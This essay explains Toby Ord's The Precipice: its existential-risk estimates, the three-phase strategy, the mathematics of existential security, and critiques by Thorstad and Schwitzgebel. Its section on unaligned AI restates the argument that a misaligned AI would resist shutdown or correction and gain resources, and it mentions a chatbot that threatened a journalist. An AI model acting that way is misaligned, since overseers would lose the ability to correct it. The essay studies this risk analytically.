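# Existential security and the three-phase strategy in Toby Ord's The Precipice

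## The argument of The Precipice and the terms it uses

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford University moral philosopher Toby Ord, is a book about the danger that humanity will destroy its own future and how it could avoid doing so. Ord's earlier work was on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He turned to the longterm future late and, as he says in the book's introduction, reluctantly.

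Ord begins his argument with the few large steps by which humanity gained power: farming about 10,000 years ago, the scientific method about 400 years ago, and industry running on fossil fuels about 200 years ago. He thinks these steps made life much better on the whole. The atomic bomb, in 1945, was different because from then on humanity was in more danger from itself than from nature. Ord calls the period that began then the Precipice, after a narrow ledge along a cliff that travellers must cross to go further.

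Ord thinks the period is dangerous because power has grown much faster than wisdom, by which he means the ability to make good decisions about humanity's future. He takes the contrast from the astronomer Carl Sagan. His main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American leaders twice came close to attacking Cuba, unaware that Soviet forces there held more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion fleet. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have ended in nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview Ord gave when the book appeared, lists among the book's facts that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Nobody has a measure of collective wisdom to compare with the growth of technology,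 so the claim that the gap is widening rests on judgement.

Ord wants more wisdom, above all in international institutions, rather than less technology. He thinks humanity needs technology to survive natural disasters in the long run, and he said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that he does not recommend trying to slow its progress.

Ord argues that the period he calls the Precipice cannot last long. His best guess is that humanity ran about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century. He puts existential risk in the present century at 1 in 6, and he expects later centuries to be worse if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. Even if the risk stayed at 1 in 6, humanity's chance of surviving would be slightly below one half over four centuries and about 16 percent over ten. The period will therefore end,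 probably within a few centuries, either because people reduce the risk or because a catastrophe occurs.

The conclusion depends on the risk estimate. At 1 percent per century, humanity would have even odds of lasting nearly 7,000 years without reducing the risk at all. Ord granted to Wiblin and colleagues that someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can still think it very important, but has to allow that the dangerous period might last a very long time.

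### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. That potential is the full range of futures open to humanity, including those it has not yet imagined. An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself, and an existential risk, given as a number, is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. *The Precipice* sorts the catastrophes by what humanity would be stuck with afterwards:

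- Extinction leaves a world without humans.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation. In conversation with the interviewer Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation standing in a terrible form, with little or no value and no way out. Ord's example is a totalitarian regime that gains power over the whole world and keeps it.

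All three depend on permanence. A disaster that killed most people alive would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt and regained the futures that had been open before. The Black Death is the nearest real case. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but, as Ord pointed out to the Future of Life Institute, civilisation did not collapse even in Europe. He excludes new dark ages from existential catastrophes for the same reason, though they would be terrible.

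Two details of Ord's definition affect how to read his risk estimates. First, he dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which can come well before the deaths. For an asteroid, this is the last date on which a deflection mission or a food stockpile could still have saved people. An estimate for the next hundred years therefore includes warming that passes the point of no return this century and ends civilisation in a later one. Second, "humanity" includes whatever *Homo sapiens* might evolve into, and even digital successors, so long as these could fulfil the potential that humans have now.

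### Why Ord thinks natural risk is small

To estimate the risk from nature, Ord relies on an argument that covers both known hazards and those nobody has discovered. Adding up the probabilities of asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars could understate the risk, because the list may be incomplete. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and the hypothesis that one killed the dinosaurs dates from 1980.

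*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r) to the power 2,000. If r were 1 percent, that chance would be about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. The chance is about 14 percent if r is 1 in 1,000, and about 82 percent if r is 1 in 10,000. Our survival so far is therefore strong evidence against high rates, but much weaker evidence about which of the low rates is correct.

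Ord and two colleagues had worked this out in more detail in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and ask which values of μ fit the fossil record. From the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived, they conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to the 1 in 10,000 that Ord uses in the book.

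Humanity's long record of survival may reflect only luck, since only a species that has survived can look back at its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply to this worry about survivorship bias that if species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would be those that did so unusually fast. They would look back on a short past, whereas humans look back on a long one. When the researchers model the arrival of science as a single chance event, the bias changes their limits by less than a factor of two. Their reply fails if science needs a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, because then every species able to ask the question would see a record at least that long. The researchers find such a rigid schedule implausible, which seems right given how much chance there is in biological and cultural change.

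The argument applies only to extinction, and only from dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. It fits natural pandemics poorly because people now live and travel in ways that may spread disease further, although medicine has also improved. It gives no reassurance about dangers that humans create. Nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years when the book came out, which provides less than one century of evidence, compared with 2,000 centuries for natural risks.

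### The 2020 estimates

Ord gives his best estimates of the risk from each source over the next hundred years. Michael Aird (2020) copied them all into a public database of such estimates, and the odds below come from his entries.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
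| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 |
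| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **about 1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **about 1 in 6** |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans, and "other anthropogenic risks" include dystopias and nanotechnology. Unaligned AI means AI that is more capable than humanity, has goals that differ from human values, and cannot be corrected by people. It is a greater risk than all the other rows combined.

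These are rounded personal judgements. Ord asks readers to take them as showing the right order of magnitude, and he allows that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Because of the rounding, the rows add up to about 19 percent, or about 18 percent if the risks are independent, while Ord gives the total as 1 in 6. He shows how he reached some of the estimates. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, to get 1 in 1,000. He published the numbers because a phrase like "grave risk" could mean anything from 1 percent to 99 percent, and because he wanted to give critics something definite to correct.

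Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage have the most science behind them, but together they contribute only about 0.3 percentage points to Ord's total of 1 in 6. Nearly all of the rest comes from technologies that were still immature in 2020 and from the two catch-all rows, which alone make up more than a quarter of the total. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that a more sceptical treatment of such thin evidence could give 1 in 1,000 for the century. Other people's estimates do not settle which figure is right. Aird records a median of 19 percent for extinction by 2100 from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, and about 1 percent for existential risk this century from the philosopher William MacAskill. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures.

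Ord's 1 in 6 estimate covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and it already assumes a serious response to the risks. People often misread it as a forecast of what happens if nobody acts. NTI's *Risky Business* describes it as the chance of human extinction "if we don't move to reduce these threats". Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate for business as usual, with humanity mostly ignoring the risks while its power grows, is about 1 in 3. He expects that warning signs and near misses will prompt people to act, and that their efforts will remove about half of the danger. He thinks a really determined effort could remove almost all of it.

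The table's estimates also reflect the time when they were made. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had since fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

### The perspective of humanity and the three phases

Ethics is usually about what a person, or sometimes a country, should do. Ord also considers what humanity should do. He calls this the perspective of humanity, which treats the species as a single agent that lives across generations, much as people already speak of a nation's interests. He described it to Fitch as asking what a wiser humanity would do if it took into account all the generations that have ever lived and the whole lifespan still ahead.

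Seen this way, humanity has a character that Ord thinks is reckless. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If that span were one eighty-year human life, humanity would be sixteen, old enough to get into serious trouble and with most of its life to come. Politicians seldom look more than two elections ahead, which is only hours on this scale. Ord calls humanity imprudent, as most people would call a teenager who risked the next sixty years for an afternoon's advantage.

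Humanity is not a single agent. Ord concedes this, telling the Future of Life Institute that the problem would not be very hard if humanity were a single player. In practice, if one country holds back, another may go ahead and create the same risk. Treating humanity as one agent therefore helps in deciding what to aim at, but it leaves open who would carry out the plan and why they would cooperate.

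What it yields is a strategy in three phases:

1. Humanity reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.
2. In the Long Reflection, a secure humanity works out what future would be best before it makes irreversible choices.
3. Humanity then acts on the answer and fulfils its potential.

The order of the phases comes from reasoning backwards from the last, which is the goal the others serve. Humanity has to reflect before it acts, because it cannot aim at the best future without knowing which one that is, and a wrong choice might be impossible to undo. That reflection would take a long time, though, and a civilisation facing a 1 in 6 risk every century is unlikely to last that long. Ord therefore writes, in a line quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that "we need first to get ourselves to safety". He sees no harm in starting to reflect now, but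 he considers safety more urgent because humanity would lose little by reflecting later and could lose its whole future by failing to reach safety.

The same reasoning lets people who disagree about the good life agree on the first phase, because survival keeps the futures they hope for possible. The reviewer doubts that the agreement is so wide. The procreation asymmetry, a view in population ethics, holds that it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living, but not in itself good to create happy people. Someone who holds this view might prefer a peaceful extinction to a long future containing some miserable lives. Ord answers that nobody can be certain of such a view, and that a surviving humanity could still choose extinction later if the view proved right. The reviewer responds that survival can close options too, since humanity might fall into a permanent dystopia and lose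 the ability to choose extinction. Ord's definition counts such a dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so the first phase has to guard against it as well as extinction. That makes security a more demanding goal than survival, and measures that help with one danger may worsen the other. For example, a world government strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology would also be well placed to become a regime that nobody can remove.

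## What existential security is and whether it can be reached

Ord defines existential security, the goal of the first phase, as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it takes two kinds of work, which he calls preserving and protecting humanity's potential. Preserving means surviving the dangers of the next few decades, through direct work on the largest risks and quick changes to norms and institutions. Protecting means building lasting safeguards against later dangers, including ones nobody can yet name. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure fire never poses a serious threat again. He thinks people can do both at once.

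Ord defines existential security as a state where existential risk is low and stays low, but the definition also needs a condition he leaves implicit, that humanity's potential is still intact. Without it, the definition would fit a world tyranny that had ended all war, suppressed every dangerous technology and made itself impossible to remove. Humanity would run almost no risk of extinction, but the existential catastrophe would already have happened, and a humanity that has lost its potential cannot lose it again. Under a tyranny that people could one day overthrow, humanity's potential would survive, but humanity would be secure only if the regime was also unlikely to become permanent.

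Other writers use the phrase differently. In a 2018 podcast interview, MacAskill described existential security as a first stage in which extinction risk falls basically to zero. Ord's version also covers collapse and dystopia, and he thinks zero risk is impossible and aiming for it might do harm. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, uses the phrase for a security policy framework that protects humankind rather than a state, and Lewis-Jones (2025) still uses it in that sense. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that such a policy could empower a global security elite whose own interests are mistaken for humanity's. They are criticizing Sears, but the warning also applies to Ord, because his safeguards also need institutions that act for humanity as a whole.

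### The risk budget

Ord describes the total risk over humanity's whole future as a budget. Each century's risk uses up part of it, and no later century can restore that part. For humanity to have a 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, the risks in each century can add up to about 10.5 percentage points, if they are spread thinly over many centuries. At 1 in 6, the risk this century alone would be nearly 17 percentage points.

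A low but constant risk is not enough. At 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5 percent of the time *Homo sapiens* has already survived. Ord contrasts this with a risk that starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

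In general, if the risk in century n is rₙ, and no rₙ is 100 percent, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. When each risk is small, that chance is close to e raised to minus the sum. Ord's series adds up to 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is 90.48 percent, very close to the exact answer.

A risk can keep falling forever and still fail this test. If the risk in century n is 1 percent divided by n, the sum of the risks over successive centuries grows without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that humanity would have an 87 percent chance of surviving a million centuries. Its chance of survival would drop to one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries, long after the last stars had burned out.

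The condition is therefore stricter than necessary for a future of finite length. In Aird's example, the risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion per year for a trillion years, and the total risk is only about 1 percent. Security requires a small total risk over however long the future lasts. A falling annual risk is one way to achieve that, though Ord writes as if it were the only way.

The following figures illustrate two paths that existential risk could take after this century. They start from Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk this century, but the later figures are not his.

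| Path of the risk | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe | The same chance if people removed all of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth each century | 17% | 21% |
| Halves each century | 70% | 84% |

On the slower path, even perfect success at preserving raises the chance by only four percentage points, because later dangers destroy most of what people saved. Better protection, which here means moving to the faster path, raises the chance far more. But if this century's risk stays at 1 in 6, the chance cannot exceed 83 percent, however safe later centuries are.

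### Why Ord thinks the risk can keep falling

Ord doubts that people would have to work harder and harder to keep existential risk falling, even if every century brought entirely new dangers. Some measures protect many centuries at once: a better understanding of the risks, habits of prudence and patience, and institutions that investigate and manage new dangers. A constant effort on these could make the risk fall from century to century. Ord also suggests that the number of new dangers may be limited, because technology may reach a ceiling. A ceiling would not remove existing dangers, though. If small groups could still make a deadly pathogen once technology had stopped advancing, the risk would stop falling before it reached a safe level.

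Ord bases his proposals on the view that governments undervalue safety. He told Wiblin and colleagues that Britain has about 1 percent of the world's people, so a British government that counts only benefits to its own citizens sees about 1 percent of the value of reducing an existential risk. It may therefore invest a hundred times too little, even without counting future generations. He also sees a strong democratic case for giving those generations a voice. Lacey's *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* describes a seminar where Ord noted that the world spends less on securing its longterm potential than on ice cream. He called for a dedicated institutional commitment starting at 1 percent of global GDP, or roughly a trillion dollars a year.

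He wants norms to change as well. Humanity should acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience, self-discipline and solidarity. Humanity could have these traits as a group even if the average person became no more patient. As evidence that morality can change quickly, he cites animal welfare and environmentalism, which became part of ordinary morality within about a generation. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, answered that factory farming and climate change had both got worse while more people came to care about them. Ord replied that Britain had improved its standards for farmed animals and almost stopped burning coal. His examples show that a new moral concern can spread fast and have some effect, but keeping risk very low for thousands of centuries would require much more.

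### What reducing this century's risk is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad asks how valuable it is to reduce present risk if later risk does not fall. In a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and its later version, *High risk, low reward*, he challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. He argues that a high estimate of the risk usually weakens this claim, although many people think it strengthens it.

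He starts with a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century has the same value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and people can change only the risk in their own. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 percent, and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1 percent. Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk. Their chance of survival rises by fr. If they survive, they gain the value of this century and the expected value of everything after it, a total of v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r.

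Removing this century's risk completely is worth one century, and halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. The starting level makes no difference because a higher risk leaves more to remove, but the future being protected is likely to be shorter. Ord made the same point to Wiblin and colleagues, though he was answering people who think a small risk is not worth reducing. He accepted that on this model reducing the risk is important, but not overwhelmingly so. He and Thorstad agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the risk will stay constant.

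If the risk is high, changing the other assumptions adds only a little to the value of reducing it. With r at 20 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the basic model, 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Thorstad also considers reducing the risk in all future centuries at once, which is close to Ord's idea of protecting. The value is then f/(1 − f) × v/r, so removing a tenth of the risk in every century is worth about 0.56v, and removing nine tenths is worth 45v. Removing nine tenths leaves a constant risk of 2 percent per century, so humanity would last only about 50 centuries on average.

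What would give the work astronomical value is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level if humanity survives. Thorstad models it as N centuries at the high risk r, followed by a lower risk s for ever. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is always less than v. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. The table gives his results for removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk.

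| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In the text of both versions, Thorstad attaches the figure of 160v to a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula gives 16v there.)

The value of reducing existential risk is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and does better to enjoy the time left.

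Ord expects the dangerous period to last a handful of centuries, and a steady fall in risk has much the same effect as a sudden drop. In the earlier illustration where risk halves each century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of lasting survival by 1.4 percentage points. If the future could last a million centuries, that would add about 14,000 centuries in expectation.

### Reasons to doubt that the risk will fall

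Technology will probably become more powerful, so at first glance existential risk should rise. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall and rejects them all.

Thorstad thinks the appeal to growing wisdom lacks detail. Greater unity would make governments care about all of humanity instead of one nation, but India and China each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. He estimates that uniting the large countries would multiply the importance they give to safety by no more than twenty, much less than the argument needs. Governments could also become more patient, but voters may reject one that is far more patient than they are. The limit of twenty leaves out another benefit of unity, which is that it would end dangerous rivalries. Ord estimates that war between great powers contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk this century,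 so ending those rivalries would be a real gain, but a small one compared with the total risk of 1 in 6.

Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Under some conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the largest dangers on Ord's list come from new technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Finally, the model describes what societies should do, but they may not do it, because safety benefits everyone and each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

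Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel there. Distant star systems might be safer, but reaching enough of them would take many millennia.

These criticisms show that the arguments for a fall in risk are weak, but not that risk won't fall. Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract of the 2022 paper. In the later version, he concludes only that it lacks good support, a claim his arguments better support.

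The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in a blog post, *Against Longtermism* (2022), and argues that the risk will probably stay high. Lasting caution requires sacrifices, and groups that leave those sacrifices to others will tend to do better. Such a group could benefit for a long time from a technology with a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million chance each year of destroying humanity before the catastrophe happened. Stopping these groups might require force, which would bring the dangers of war. Even a fully cooperative humanity might come to depend so heavily on one system that a single failure could end it. Schwitzgebel thinks a risk of 1 in 100 per century or more is likely to continue. At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance of surviving a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

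His argument depends on continued competition. Enforcing common rules worldwide would weaken the pressure he describes, but it would require strong, durable institutions, which carry the risk of permanent tyranny.

### How much a small chance of safety matters

Ord's defenders do not need to show that the risk will probably fall. A reader commented on Schwitzgebel's post that even if there is a 99 percent chance that high risk is unavoidable, the remaining 1 percent still matters most, because a safe future would be so much longer. Schwitzgebel agreed that 1 percent might be reasonable and that his argument would then need support from other arguments, such as the claim that nobody knows which actions today would help people a million years from now.

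When Wiblin and colleagues interviewed Ord in 2020, Wiblin put a general form of this reply to him, and Ord worked through an example. Suppose the risk per century might be 50 percent, 2 percent or one in a million. Humanity would then last 2, 50 or a million centuries on average. If the three cases are equally likely, the safest one accounts for more than 99.99 percent of humanity's expected lifespan. Ord compared this to the economist Martin Weitzman's work on discounting future benefits when the right discount rate is uncertain. Koehler made a related argument, that people might as well focus on the cases where the risk will fall. Ord thought this could well be right but said it was not central to his book.

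The example is a weaker reason to act now than it looks. The risk is constant over time in each of the three cases, so Thorstad's result holds in all of them, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv. In the safest case the future is very long, but there is little risk to remove. Present action can have astronomical value only if the risk is high now and low later in the same case, which is the time of perils hypothesis.

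A modest degree of belief in the hypothesis may still be enough to make reducing risk very valuable. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that humanity faces a 20 percent risk in each of the next two centuries and a risk of one in a million per century after that. By Thorstad's formula, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. If that chance is only one in a million, the hypothesis adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk.

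Humanity lived through about 2,000 centuries of low existential risk, so anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of today's risk already believes that it has jumped. It could stay high or fall again, and there is no strong evidence for either outcome. The technology that raised the risk is unlikely to disappear, and the hypothesis that the risk will fall requires the drop to be both early and very large. These are good reasons to think the hypothesis unlikely, but they seem far too weak to justify odds of a million to one against it.

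In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. This is a large omission, because unaligned AI accounts for more than half of the total existential risk that Ord estimates for this century.

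## Unaligned AI as the largest risk, and how Ord's view has changed since 2020

Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI combines two judgements, which he explained to Wiblin and colleagues in 2020. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years. If they did, he gave humanity an 80 percent chance of coming through the transition in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of failure, and 20 percent of 50 percent is 10 percent.

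Ord supports the second judgement by arguing that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens to life on Earth because of their intelligence. He means intelligence in a broad sense, which includes the ability to communicate, learn, and work together within and between generations. If people built something that surpassed them in these abilities, they would give up the advantage their control depends on.

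In *The Precipice*, Ord also explains why an AI that could take control might have a reason to, using an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody knows how to specify human values completely, so a system built to pursue a goal will probably pursue one that differs from what people want. Whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it.

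Ord's 10 percent estimate for unaligned AI is the chance that humanity loses control of the future "in a negative way", which could mean extinction or a permanent dystopia.

The argument's weakest step is from what would be useful to a system to what the system would do. Staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, but it doesn't follow that training produces a system with one fixed goal that it pursues everywhere and plans far ahead to achieve. A system that expects to lose a struggle also has a reason to cooperate. Ord made a related point in July 2026, when he said that AI now improves through a gradual loop involving thousands of researchers, who can watch their systems and correct them. In the older picture, researchers had to get human values exactly right before starting an irreversible process. These are reasons to lower the 20 percent, though not to near zero, since developers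 reward their systems for persisting at long and difficult tasks.

Some other estimates are much higher. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50 percent. That outcome is narrower than the one Ord estimates, yet Irving thinks it is five times as likely. Their disagreement cannot be only about when such AI will arrive, because Ord's estimate would rise only to 20 percent if its arrival were certain.

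A much lower estimate of the risk from AI would change its ranking more than it would weaken the case for acting. At 2 percent, AI would rank below engineered pandemics but would still be 20 times as large a risk as nuclear war. Ord pointed out in July 2026 that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, not counting future generations.

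### The Precipice Revisited

In February 2024, Ord revisited four of the largest risks in a talk at a conference for effective altruists. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading between the lowest two of the four standard pathways, far below the highest, on which many of the direst predictions are based. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, had also narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote the book, the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The new range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 percent chance of less than 5°C. Very mild warming had also become less likely, but most of the existential risk comes from extreme warming. Ord noted that people had lowered the risk by cutting emissions, whereas the research on sensitivity showed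 that the risk had been lower all along.

Nuclear risk had risen. In the book, Ord had called war between great powers in the coming decade almost unthinkable, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. Ord expected stockpiles to grow after falling since 1986. Larger stockpiles matter for his estimate of 1 in 1,000, which he had kept low partly because nobody knew how a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after supplying about 45 percent of the field's money.

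Ord found the evidence on pandemics mixed. He had written that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. Covid united people for a few months, until they divided along the usual national and political lines. Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Researchers kept making pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory, even though credible investigations were about evenly split on whether a laboratory escape had started Covid.

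On the positive side, several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord also had high hopes for two protective technologies: metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms, and cleaner indoor air through filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light. Both work against unknown diseases and require little from the public, and research on them does not help attackers. However, AI language models could increase the danger by helping more people learn how to make a pandemic weapon, which would make it more likely that one of them wants to use it.

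His verdict on AI itself was also mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaZero. They learned by reinforcement, in which training strengthens whatever leads to victory, and had no information about human values. By 2024, the leading systems were language models, which learned mainly by predicting human writing. They were not inherently agents, so the scenario in the book did not directly apply to them. Ord hoped that developers might use a safe non-agent system to help make agents safe, or that governments might ban advanced agents and keep the benefits of other systems. Language models had also been trained on roughly a trillion words, full of people's judgements of one another's conduct, so the remaining difficulty was to make human values guide their behaviour.

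Ord thought that human writing might also limit these models. It would quickly raise their abilities to the human level, but they might stop there unless someone found a new approach. Even then, progress might return to a slower pace.

Ord was more worried about the companies. Language models need so much computing power that AI labs that had been rather academic came to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly. In 2023, Microsoft challenged Google's search business with a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist. Ord thought the chatbot was simulating a vengeful character and had no real aim of revenge, but the episode showed how fast a company would release a badly flawed system. Google responded by merging its two AI labs and pushing them towards products. Ord feared that this race would bring riskier releases and more resistance to regulation, and that a lab would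 find it harder to stop if its own system looked dangerous.

But governments had begun to act. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the release of ChatGPT a month later brought the subject to public attention. In 2023, leading AI researchers signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and President Biden issued an executive order on the safety of the most advanced systems. At a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

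Ord gave no new probabilities. He had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had moved that far. He ended by assessing progress toward existential security. He thought humanity was still mainly dealing with immediate dangers, the work he calls preserving, but he also saw a start on the lasting norms and institutions that protecting requires. The United Nations and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, had begun to treat existential risk as a priority. One British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* at the United Nations, and another had held the AI summit. Ord expected that building treaties and institutions would take decades, but he thought things were "moving in the right direction".

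### The talk compared with AI in December 2026

Several of the hopeful parts of Ord's talk are now out of date. Language models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ord had foreseen that people would build such agents, but developers did not wait for a safe non-agent system to help them, and governments did not ban advanced agents.

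Training has also changed. Ord explained in July 2026 that the newer reasoning models improved at mathematics and coding by attempting problems repeatedly, checking the answers and reinforcing what worked. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned than to predicting text. It revives part of the book's concern, because a system that learns from success may pursue success in ways its developers never intended. Unlike AlphaZero, though, these models also contain a great deal of information about human values.

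AI has passed the human level in parts of mathematics. It disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which impressed Ord, and in November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ord had said that language models might stop at the human level without a new approach, so the new training method explains why they did not. He thought progress might be slower after such a change, but it has not been. In July, he still saw a gap between proving theorems and deciding which questions are interesting or inventing a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

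His optimism about governance has proved least justified in the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The world is therefore not clearly moving towards existential security on AI, the risk that Ord ranks highest.

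### Ord's forecasts and the evidence of November 2026

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, Ord stressed how much computing power AI progress requires. Halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computation, so a tenfold increase removes only about 11 percent of it.

Ord set out his own forecast for transformative AI in March 2026, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought. He defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance within five years. Well-informed people disagree widely about the date, and most of them are individually unsure. Ord thinks a narrow range is unreasonable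 because it assumes that one's peers almost never see more clearly than oneself.

He concludes that governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, but not plan only for that case. Projects that take years can still be worthwhile. For example, a book that needs five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value if there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first.

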